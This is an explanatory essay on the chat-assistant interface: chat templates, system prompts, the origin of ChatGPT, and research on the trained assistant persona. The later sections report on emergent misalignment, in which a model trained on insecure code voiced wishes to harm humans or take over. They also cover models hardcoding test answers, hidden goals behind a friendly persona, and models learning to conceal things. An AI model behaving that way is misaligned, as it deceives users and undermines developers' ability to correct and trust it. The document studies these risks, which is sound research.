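# Safety consequences of the chat-assistant interface as the default way people use AI

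## The parts of the chat-assistant format

A chat assistant is software that exchanges messages with a person, one reply per message, in the voice of a single AI character. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples, and for most people, using AI means using a chat assistant. Some other AI systems have no character and hold no conversation, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and FourCastNet, which forecasts weather. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) cite both in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* to argue that chat is not a neutral choice of interface. Whether they are right depends on what "chat" covers, which includes parts that users don't see on the screen.

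### From typed message to reply

Every chat assistant runs on a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece (a "token") at a time. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of books, news articles, code and forum threads. At that stage it is a base model, and it only continues documents. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They gave a base model the start of a story about Linda, who wants a job reference from her ex-colleague David, who secretly wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the model had to represent what each character wanted, and neither character was an AI assistant.

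A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) includes a sample in which GPT-3 received only a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was continuing a likely pattern, as if the line came from a random web page, and a page with one such instruction may well contain a list of them.

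The same request can also be placed inside a transcript. The transcript opens with text introducing a helpful AI assistant, followed by the label "Human", the request, and, on a new line, the label "Assistant" with nothing after it. The model is unchanged and still only continues the text, but now the most likely continuation is an explanation of the moon landing for a child, written in the voice of the character labeled "Assistant".

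Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, got a working assistant by placing 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, ahead of the user's message. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the model still often avoided harmful behavior, which they attributed to the "personality" the prompt had given it. Even a word or two can change how a model responds. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), an apologetic opening led a base model to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, including one about stopping a Python process. Starting with "Okay" instead made its refusals more selective, closer to those of versions trained as assistants.

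A base model can continue past the end of the assistant's reply, writing the human's next message and then the assistant's answer to it. Askell and colleagues therefore ended the reply when the model produced the string "Human:". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for a test in which plain "User" and "Assistant" lines replaced a trained model's usual format. So the assistant gives one reply per turn partly because ordinary software cuts the model off.

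Instead of typed labels, current assistants use a chat template, a fixed pattern of hidden markers that indicate where each message begins and ends, and whether it comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. The chat is still a single sequence of tokens for the model to continue, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains in its guide *Chat templates*. If the software leaves out the final marker, which opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

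OpenAI (2025) documents one such template, called Harmony. Suppose a user asks what 2 + 2 is. The software writes a start marker, the word "user", a marker for the beginning of the content, the question and an end marker. It then writes another start marker and the word "assistant", and the model generates the rest. The model first produces a line of working (simple arithmetic, provide answer) in a separate channel. OpenAI tells developers not to show this channel to users, because the model was not trained to meet the same safety standards there as in its final answers. The model then writes "2 + 2 = 4" in the channel for final answers, followed by a stop marker. The conversation seems continuous because the software resends it with each new message. If the user next asks about 9 / 2, the software sends the first question and answer, without the working, followed by the new question.

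A chat usually also includes a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that comes before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps start every conversation with one to supply recent information and encourage certain behaviors, such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, but not the versions used when web search is turned on.

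These instructions can shape an assistant's manner in detail. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for two successive models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The newer prompt adds a long section on copyright and an instruction to avoid the word "genuinely". According to an AI-written summary that Willison published with the comparison, it also drops rules against thanking users for reaching out and inviting them to keep talking, rules that were meant to discourage dependence. A company can make such edits without releasing a new model. Anthropic, for example, revised the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 three months after writing the first one.

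### Training the character

Template markers are meaningless to a model that hasn't been trained on them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) included a small Qwen base model, which produced gibberish when given prompts in chat format. "Human" and "Assistant" work on a base model because they are ordinary words in a familiar kind of document. The special markers acquire their meaning in post-training, when developers turn a base model into an assistant. They train it on dialogues and adjust it until the text in the assistant's turns is closer to what they want. According to Marks and colleagues, a model that can already write many characters learns to write one of them, the assistant persona, in much more detail, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

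Much of this work is preference training, which rewards replies that people judge better. OpenAI described an early version in its 2022 announcement. First, people wrote example answers to prompts that customers had submitted, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, people ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted GPT-3 so that its outputs scored well with the reward model. The resulting model, InstructGPT, answered the bare moon-landing request with a sentence about people going to the moon and taking pictures.

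That before-and-after pair shows the effect of training, not of the chat format, because it compares two differently trained models on the same unwrapped line. Training adds something that wrapping alone does not, since people preferred InstructGPT's outputs even when GPT-3 was given an introductory text that put it into an instruction-following mode. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT's additional training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training.

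### Four things that usually arrive together

The chat-assistant format has four parts. The user and the assistant take turns communicating in natural language, the assistant always responds as a single persona, and each of its turns gives one finished answer. The fourth part is that both the model's training and the company's business depend on users' approval of those answers. Developers can change each part without changing the others.

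Take the turns first. OpenAI's Harmony documentation includes a shopping assistant whose output must follow a fixed structure, a list of items and nothing else. An app could show that list as boxes to tick. The model and its training stay as they were, and so does the line in the prompt calling it a helpful shopping assistant. In the example the user still types a sentence, though an app could just as well assemble that sentence from a form. (The instruction alone doesn't guarantee the structure, so the software also has to enforce it while the model is writing.)

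A developer can change the persona without changing the turn structure. Hugging Face's sample system prompt asks for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the model's answer to a question about how many helicopters a human can eat is courteous and full of "mateys". A developer could also ask for two characters who disagree. A model that can write both Linda and David is not inherently limited to one voice, but post-training and a template with a single assistant role narrow the range of characters it plays.

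Askell and colleagues' interface showed two replies at each turn by default instead of a single answer, but was otherwise a conversation with an AI assistant. They typically asked users to pick the more helpful and honest reply, so that they could compare models and gather training data. When the two replies differed, users had a reason to doubt both, which they would not have had with a single reply.

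Their prompted assistant also shows that a chat character can exist without approval training, since it needed only a base model and some sample conversations. Business incentives are also separate, because a company can change how it makes money without changing the model or the interface. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* refers to a public commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Such a commitment is weak evidence of what a company will do under pressure, but it concerns a decision unrelated to the interface.

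The oldest evidence on conversation comes from a program that had no approval training. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes software that picked out keywords and turned users' statements back into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Users credited it with background knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves. Typed conversation and a role in which ignorance looked natural were enough to make people attribute understanding to a machine.

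### Why the effects are hard to separate

For safety, it matters which of the four parts causes each effect. Suppose an assistant agrees with a user who is wrong. If approval training causes this, giving the same model a form instead of a chat window will probably not fix it. If the social pull of conversation causes it, a form might help and retraining might do little. It is also unclear which parts lead users to trust an assistant too much, or affect how the assistant behaves when it takes actions on a user's behalf.

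Most studies compare chat models with one another, so their results can rank the models but cannot measure what the chat interface contributes. Comparisons with something other than chat often change several things at once. Ghosh and colleagues compare a chatbot's single reply with a search engine's list of sources, which differ in the number of answers, the presence of a character and the authorship of the text. They also object that different chatbots give much the same answers, but they attribute this to shared training data, overlapping preference training and similar model designs, all of which would remain if the interface changed. Their argument relies on other people's studies and includes no interface experiment.

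Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, ran a cleaner comparison on a narrow point, which is that assistants often say things like "I'm just an AI" when someone asks about their inner life. Maczan asked eight small open models, none above 9 billion parameters, the same questions with and without the chat template, leaving the trained models unchanged. With the template, 53% of replies to questions about the model itself contained such a disclaimer. Without it, 36% did, and claims of feeling or experience rose from 1% to 15%. The pattern held in all eight models. The disclaimer reads like the assistant's considered statement about its own nature, but whether it appears depends partly on template markers that the user never sees.

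The corresponding base models, working from plain text, produced disclaimers 12% of the time. Training seems to account for 24 points of the rise from 12% to 53% and the template for the other 17, but this split is uncertain. A full test would need a fourth condition, the base model with the template, and the Qwen gibberish suggests that the output from that condition may not be worth scoring. The template quite possibly has an effect only because of training.

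Maczan's experiment also had no users. An AI model scored the replies, and a person checked 87 of them. An equivalent test for trust or over-reliance would give everyone the same answers from the same model, but some people would use a chat window and others a different interface. Few researchers have run such a test, which requires two working interfaces and a new group of participants, whereas comparing two chat models can require little more than a list of prompts.

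## How chat became the default and what keeps it there

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as a service for software developers, whose programs sent it text to continue. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which ran on an updated version of GPT-3, and within months talking to an assistant was the normal way to use a language model. Several groups had already settled on the chat format, some for reasons that had little to do with what the public might want.

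### Before ChatGPT

Chatbots are much older than language models. Reboot's *Talk Is Cheap* lists successors to ELIZA including PARRY, ALICE and Jabberwacky, each with its own name and personality. With a language model, anyone who could write a paragraph could make a chatbot. AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on GPT-2, let players write their own scenarios from December 2019. One popular scenario introduced a conversation between a human and an advanced AI that was friendly and very helpful.

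In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used the same trick for alignment research, meaning work on getting AI systems to do what people want. Two of them wrote the 14 sample conversations ad hoc, before the team had any tests to tune them on. The team wanted to know whether a general system could be helpful, honest and harmless at once. They preferred open-ended dialogue for their research because a system that accepts any request can fail in a huge variety of ways, so researchers who probe it see more of the failures.

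The team could also use one dialogue window to compare models and collect feedback, and a very similar one for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find where it fails. Separate tools for tasks such as summarizing and coding would probably have needed separate tests and raters.

The researchers also found a way to drop the 4,600-word prompt. They trained a model to respond without the prompt as the original model did with it, a procedure they named context distillation. They still expected prompting to have serious limits as a way to align models. They warned that a model imitating a humble, honest expert may only look honest and could, for instance, falsely imply that it can book a flight.

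OpenAI's InstructGPT, from January 2022, followed single instructions and was not designed for conversation. A month earlier, the company had WebGPT, a project that searched the internet and wrote answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team liked WebGPT's conversational interface and began connecting a similar one to GPT-3.5, an updated version of GPT-3. They called the result "Chat with GPT-3.5".

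According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), GPT-3 often didn't produce quite what a user wanted, and one team hoped to improve it with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its better attempts. A chatbot seemed a good candidate because people in a dialogue react constantly, and their reactions indicate when the model has done well. So the chat window was partly an easy way for researchers at both companies to collect human judgments of a model's behavior.

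### The launch

To train ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, sometimes with suggestions from a model. It mixed in its InstructGPT examples, converted into dialogue. The ranking and reward steps followed InstructGPT's, except that the replies came from conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI therefore trained the model for conversation before anyone outside the company had shown much interest in chatting with one.

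The first testers were not very interested. Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI, told Kahn that the testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about. According to The Verge, the team also shared a prototype with about 50 friends and family members, and roughly 10% of them, or about five people, used it every day. Two of the five, both startup founders, reportedly talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

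In the fall of 2022, OpenAI shelved the chatbot to concentrate on domain-specific alternatives, according to a Forbes article that Willison (2025) quotes. It changed course in November, after those alternatives failed to catch on among its own staff and image generators such as Stable Diffusion drew wide attention to AI. Brockman told Forbes that nobody on the team had been "that enamored" of ChatGPT. Kahn adds that the company lacked the right data to train expert systems.

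The Verge's interviews focus more on an argument within the team. Some members wanted a tool for meetings, writing or coding, while John Schulman, another cofounder, wanted to keep the product general and release it early. Others preferred to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development. Schulman made the final decision with two weeks of November left, and the team spent most of that time red-teaming.

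Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected a success. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to one employee in an Atlantic article excerpted in Willison (2023). Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI* notes that the article drew on interviews with ten current and former staff. In The Verge's somewhat different account, most guesses in a poll fell between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues dismissed one suggestion of a million as wildly optimistic. The two accounts may describe separate contests. A million people had used ChatGPT within five days, and more than 30 million within two months.

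The low expectations affected the safety work. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the team didn't regard the model as a completely new risk. It produced some unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5, which was already available, produced the same ones. Limited tests also suggested that ChatGPT was a bit more factual than earlier models. These comparisons of model outputs don't show whether people would trust the same text more if a helpful character delivered it, or what would happen when tens of millions of people were reading it. The Atlantic reported that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice that ChatGPT had launched.

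### Did chat win on its merits?

There is a good case that chat became the default because it works well for both users and the companies that build it. Users need no manual, since they can type a request as they would to a colleague and then correct the result. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT was better at inferring what people meant, and that they could get what they wanted by going back and forth. Chat also handles almost any task. Kahn's examples from the first 24 hours include debugging code, a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, a Seinfeld script and medical questions. A company that builds one text box doesn't have to guess which of these tasks people will want or collect special data for each, which had caused trouble for OpenAI's expert systems.

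ChatGPT's release was a rough natural experiment on the effect of a chat interface. Schulman said ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from those of its predecessors, and Jan Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Greater capability is therefore a poor explanation for ChatGPT's popularity, which Leike said "we don't understand." But several other things changed along with the interface. ChatGPT was free, it was the first of these models that OpenAI pitched to the public, and it had new training on conversations, which Liam Fedus, who worked on it, credited with a big positive effect. Earlier in 2022, OpenAI had also demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft developer conference, and almost nobody cared.

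OpenAI's launch announcement credits the dialogue format with letting ChatGPT answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and reject inappropriate requests. Answering follow-up questions requires a conversation, but a model can challenge a premise without one. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT's first reply pointed out that he had died in 1506, and then described what the visit might be like anyway. There was no earlier exchange, so the improvement must come from training (or from chance, since this is a single example that OpenAI picked). A form with the same model behind it could have corrected the user just as well.

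The launch is also weak evidence that people prefer chat to task-specific tools. OpenAI rejected the alternatives to ChatGPT before the public could try them, and Kahn describes those alternatives as expert chatbots. If that is right, the company was choosing between one general chatbot and several specialized ones. The record supports only the conclusion that a general assistant was easier to build and release than a set of expert ones, and that people liked it very much once it was free. We can't tell from the launch whether they would have liked a good set of tools as much, or used them more safely.

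### What holds the format in place

Chat now has advantages that a new interface would lack, including the data from users' conversations. OpenAI's launch announcement asked users to report bad outputs through the chat window and offered a chance to win up to $500 in credits for feedback. Within weeks the team was releasing updates in response, for example to make answers less wordy. "All of the data that we're seeing feeds into a future model," Agarwal told Heaven.

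A stored conversation contains a request, a reply and often the user's next message, which may indicate whether the reply helped. Developers can turn these records into training examples with little reworking, because the model they are training will use the same format. A company with a new kind of interface starts with no such records. Its early versions will probably be worse for that reason alone, and users may then blame the interface.

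Human feedback also trains chat models to reply in whatever way raters happen to like. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT was often too wordy, and attributed this partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Leike told Heaven that nobody explicitly put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but that raters ranked it highly.

Developers' tools now use the chat format too. In January 2023, Kahn reported, OpenAI announced a waiting list for a commercial version of ChatGPT that other companies could build into their own products. Because today's models use a chat template, a programmer who wants a model to fill in a form or sort a spreadsheet usually still sends a "user" message and gets an "assistant" message back. This affects people who use the finished product less than it might seem, because the programmer can hide the messages behind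 any interface, but a chat window takes the least work to build.

Many tests of models are also built around conversation. Askell and colleagues wrote their evaluations of helpfulness, honesty and harm as dialogues and shared them through BIG-bench, a public collection of tests. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking that started in 2023, shows visitors replies from two anonymous models and asks them to vote for one. A company can raise its model's place in such a ranking by improving its chat replies, but not by building a better screen for comparing insurance policies, even if that screen prevents many mistakes.

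Web text about ChatGPT also helps keep chat the default. The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, too early to learn its role from pages about ChatGPT, but later models could. Schulman recalled that his Twitter feed was filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the days after the launch, and developers train new base models on large amounts of web text. This may be one reason why the base models in Maczan's experiment sometimes issued an AI disclaimer despite having no assistant training. If so, a model can now produce the assistant character with less prompting than Anthropic needed in 2021, while there is no comparable body of examples for a tool without a character. Nobody has measured how much this affects the choice of interface, but it probably matters less than conversation data, because developers can train a model to behave differently.

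ChatGPT established the chatbot as the main interface to language models and prompted Google and Microsoft to release their own, Bard (later Gemini) and the Bing chatbot, according to a summary of The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. Someone who has learned to use one of these products can use the others right away. The chat habit has since spread to search. In *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?*, Battelle (2026) describes typing longer and less precise questions into Google, expecting AI Mode, a chatbot interface inside the search engine, to handle them.

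The chat interface has lasted longer than OpenAI's own staff expected. In late 2024, Nick Turley, then ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that he would be "very surprised" if ChatGPT still looked like a chatbot a year later. Two years later, its main interface is still chat. Turley also said that he expected chat to seem as dated as 1990s instant messaging, and that the team had not meant to build a chatbot.

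Chat may have remained the default because of the models' limits as well as users' habits. In 2023 OpenAI tried to extend ChatGPT with plugins, which connected it to web search and to outside apps such as Gmail. Brockman later said that they "didn't work at all because the models weren't ready," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cofounder envisions "almost no interface" future where nobody learns software anymore*. On his account, people stayed in the chat window partly because models could not yet do much outside it. Models have quickly been getting better at such work, so if he is right, chat should become less dominant even if users' habits stay the same.

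Lawmakers have begun to pass laws about chatbots. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots". The law defines these as AI systems with a natural-language interface that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over repeated interactions. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. The law exempts some bots, including those used only for customer service. It is less clear whether a general assistant is covered, because that depends on its social capabilities and not on the purpose for which the company sells it.

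Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that they know it is an AI, unless this is already obvious. The requirement covers talking kiosks as well as chat windows, and the Act set August 2, 2026 as its starting date.

Law currently looks like the weakest of these forces. Neither of these laws requires anyone to offer a chatbot, and both make offering one more expensive, which might push some companies toward plainer tools. The laws also favor chatbots indirectly, because a company with a chatbot knows roughly what disclosure should look like (a line of text that identifies the AI), whereas its lawyers may have to work that out from scratch for an unusual interface.

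### How many people use chat, and how many have moved on

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). It had more than 100 million paid subscriptions, roughly one for every twelve weekly users. That total includes business plans, so it isn't directly comparable with the 50 million consumer subscriptions OpenAI announced in February.

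Growth sped up during the year. At the end of July, OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). OpenAI's Adam Fry said in an interview that ChatGPT had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, and that its volume of search-like queries was about a fifth of Google's (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, 2026). Big Technology's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the same interview, gives 250 million weekly users for voice, which includes both dictation and spoken conversation. In spoken conversation, users talk instead of typing, but a single character still answers them.

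The largest AI feature outside chat may be Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with ordinary search results. They passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. That is about twice ChatGPT's audience, but the figures are not directly comparable, because Google's is monthly and OpenAI's is weekly, and many people are surely in both. Someone who gets an AI summary when searching for a train timetable also hasn't chosen to use AI the way someone who opens ChatGPT has. Nor is every embedded feature a move away from chat, since Google's AI Mode, which had more than a billion users by September on Battelle's account, brings conversation into search.

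Agents, which take actions such as placing an order through other software, are harder to count, because the number of ChatGPT users doesn't show how many have delegated a task this way. One small indication is that AI checkouts accounted for less than 1% of Black Friday payments in 2026, according to *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026). People have good reason to be slow to delegate spending, so agents' share is probably higher in work such as programming. But the figure doesn't support the idea that most consumers have already moved from asking AI questions to having it carry out tasks.

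Meanwhile, OpenAI is bringing its agents closer to chat. It decided to merge the ChatGPT desktop app with the one for Codex, its coding agent, and 9to5Mac's *OpenAI president admits new ChatGPT desktop app is ‘kind of a mess’* reports that Brockman now plans an interface without separate tabs. He has also said he wants "almost no interface", with ChatGPT as an invisible layer to which people hand off digital tasks. For now, people still hand them off through conversation. Dots, the always-on agent that OpenAI released worldwide to paying users in December, can keep working when nobody is typing, and Pro subscribers can text it.

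## The single assistant character and how it drifts

Someone who texts an agent about a delivery is dealing with the same character as someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or for comfort after a funeral. Developers do much of their safety work on this character, training it to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests, then checking how it answers. This work protects users only if the model stays in character and the character determines what the model does.

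### How training selects a character

Marks and colleagues call their account of the assistant, in which post-training develops one of a base model's many characters, the persona selection model. After pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, the "Assistant" in a transcript could still turn out to be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training narrows the range. Each training example pairs an input with an output, and the account treats the pair as evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters who would plausibly have given that output gain weight, and the rest lose it. For an input x and an output y:

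new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that this character would answer x with y

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Marks and colleagues think real training follows it only loosely. They also stress that training leaves a range of possible Assistants, so the conversation can still shift the character. In their explanation, prompts packed with examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests work as attacks because the examples are strong evidence that this particular Assistant obeys everything.

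Some of the best evidence for the account comes from training that goes wrong. In an experiment described by Marks and colleagues, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. Afterward the model also expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. When training on one bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general, researchers call it emergent misalignment. According to the persona selection model, this happens because training favors characters who would write such code. A programmer who slips security holes into a customer's software is probably not a competent and ethical assistant, and may well be malicious, so the training makes the model more likely to act as a malicious character.

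If this explanation is right, an innocent reason for the code should prevent the damage. Other researchers tested this by training a model on the same insecure code but rewriting the user's prompts to ask for it, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this technique, called inoculation prompting, to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

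Without the inoculation result, emergent misalignment would be weaker evidence, because the explanation is easy to supply afterward. Careless programmers write most insecure code, so the same theory could also have explained a model that merely became careless. It is harder to think of another explanation for a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this.

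Marks and colleagues also report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that was stronger in misaligned versions of the model. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The training that caused the misalignment had apparently brought out a type of character that the model had already learned from its earlier training data.

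Some of the assistant's human manner may come from the model rather than the chat window. A Claude model running a vending-machine business once told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, which nobody would train an assistant to write. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter version of the argument written for the public, says that human-like behavior is the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. If so, moving the same model behind a form would hide much of the character from users but would not remove it.

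### Whether the character is all there is

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system with agency. By agency they roughly mean preferring some outcomes, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcomes. On one view, the underlying model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. People who hold this view often draw the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

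They also describe a possibility in between, a "router" that chooses which character to play. If a company trains an assistant to keep users engaged, the model might learn to try out characters until one holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it, and someone who examined only the characters would miss the problem.

The evidence so far is mixed. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using any chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data file for a programming notebook. A base model might do the same, and there was no sign of a hidden agent with its own plans. *What Claude Saw Below* describes a similar glitch in which Claude produced mathematical operations, unintelligible fragments and what looked like a user's request to make a story about a duck "more mature and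 dark". Marks and colleagues interpret comparable failures as the assistant character breaking down and the model returning to continuing documents.

A coin-flip experiment suggests the opposite. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin would decide between two tasks, a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water supply, and had the model continue the user's sentence about how the coin landed. The model chose the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the poisoning outcome 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the corresponding base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences therefore influenced text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The character's traits may affect everything the model writes, or the model itself may have acquired the preferences, and the experiment can't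 distinguish between these explanations.

The answer affects how much developers can rely on character training. *are we aligning the model or just its mask* argues that techniques that work on the character might be most of what is needed if the operating-system view is close to the truth, but are insufficient if the shoggoth view is closer. Marks and colleagues expect much heavier post-training to give models more opportunity to develop goals outside any character, though they did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more pessimistic. It argues that even a human-like character would not grow into a superintelligence the way a human would, and so would end up with different values. If that is right, a character could still help keep today's assistants honest, but it would not be a permanent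 solution.

### An under-specified character

Selecting a character works best when the character is well developed. nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that the assistant started out as barely a character. Early descriptions, such as the sample conversations by Askell and colleagues, established that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI but left most of its personality and motives blank. Later models had to fill in the rest, partly from what people had written about earlier models. That material includes many predictions that AI will turn against humanity, as well as reports of experiments in which researchers deceived models to see how they would behave. nostalgebraist worries that developers are unintentionally writing their assistants into a story that ends badly.

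Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of this but doubted that writing about AI risk does much harm. In a reply to nostalgebraist, he imagined a model with only two possible characters, a good one and a bad one. More discussion of misaligned AI might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, but he argued that post-training has a much larger effect and would determine which character the model ended up with. Vivek Hebbar objected that training may not work enough like Bayesian updating for this comparison to hold, and thought the argument reduced the worry by a factor of two at best.

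Later evidence supports Hebbar's caution. Marks and colleagues report that when Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's pre-training data, the post-trained assistant behaved worse. Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. So post-training does not erase the effect of what the model has read about AI, at least at the scale of that experiment.

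A writer called janus was more concerned about how developers respond to such influences. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for a volatile persona named Sydney. In a thought experiment, janus imagined that later base models tended to imitate Sydney and that developers penalized every mention of it. The models would still know about Sydney but would learn to hide it, and they might start hiding other things too. In janus's view, developers would do better to train an assistant that can discuss what happened and explain why it behaves differently. Though hypothetical, this follows the same logic as inoculation prompting, because the effect in both cases depends on what the training implies about the character.

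Sam Marks thought developers could not fix the problem by surrounding AI with better stories. Developers will sometimes accidentally reward bad behavior, such as when a model passes a programming test by writing the expected answers into its code. Users can also tell the model things, true or false, that suggest humans are its enemies. Marks put more hope in better supervision of training, and was interested in telling models during training that a particular shortcut is allowed.

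Others questioned whether the gap in the character was anything special. David Krueger suspected that "the void" was a new name for an old problem, in which training doesn't fully determine a model's goals and the model ends up with the wrong ones. Richard Ngo pointed out that people also start with incomplete identities. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and work out the details later. *Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025) similarly compares the assistant to improvising actors and to people who change how they speak in different company. The comparison has limits, because hunger, fatigue and a lifetime of memories constrain which characters a person can be, and a language model has none of these.

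### Writing the character down

Chris Leong replied to the essay that the gap had already narrowed, because developers were putting more effort into specifying in detail how their models should behave. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* calls the 2021 description of the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless arguably the first public specification of its character. A year later, Anthropic's preference training covered only helpfulness and harmlessness, because the researchers believed that techniques other than human feedback might teach honesty better.

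In December 2022 Anthropic introduced a constitution, a plain-text list of principles that a model used during its own training. The model criticized and revised its answers by checking, for example, whether they were truthful or encouraged violence. It also used the principles to compare answers, which produced preference data without a human rating each comparison.

Marks and colleagues describe Claude's current constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character for the model to draw on. An AI assistant needs some traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory, or with people turning it off or modifying it. Without a description of such a character, the model has to draw on existing ones, and the best-known AIs in fiction include HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

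OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Publishing such documents lets outsiders compare an assistant's behavior with what the company says it intended, which is hard to do with the separate preferences of thousands of raters. But outsiders can't tell from a document whether the model will stay in character through a long, difficult conversation.

### Measuring the distance from the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure this from inside a model. The researchers used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers wanted to know where the Assistant is in this space relative to other characters.

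The researchers drew up 275 roles with help from another AI model, ranging from consultants and gamers to ghosts and hive minds, and wrote five system prompts for each role. They then asked each model 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. An AI judge sorted the answers by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role with enough successful answers, the researchers averaged the model's activations to get a single point. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model in its normal state.

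The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of the fully played roles to the average of the normal answers:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across fully played roles

A reply's position along this line indicates how Assistant-like the model is while writing it. The line also matched the main way the roles differed from one another. In all three models, evaluators, reviewers and consultants were toward one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters toward the other, with the normal Assistant close to the professional extreme. The ordering was very similar across the models (correlations above 0.92), although they come from different companies.

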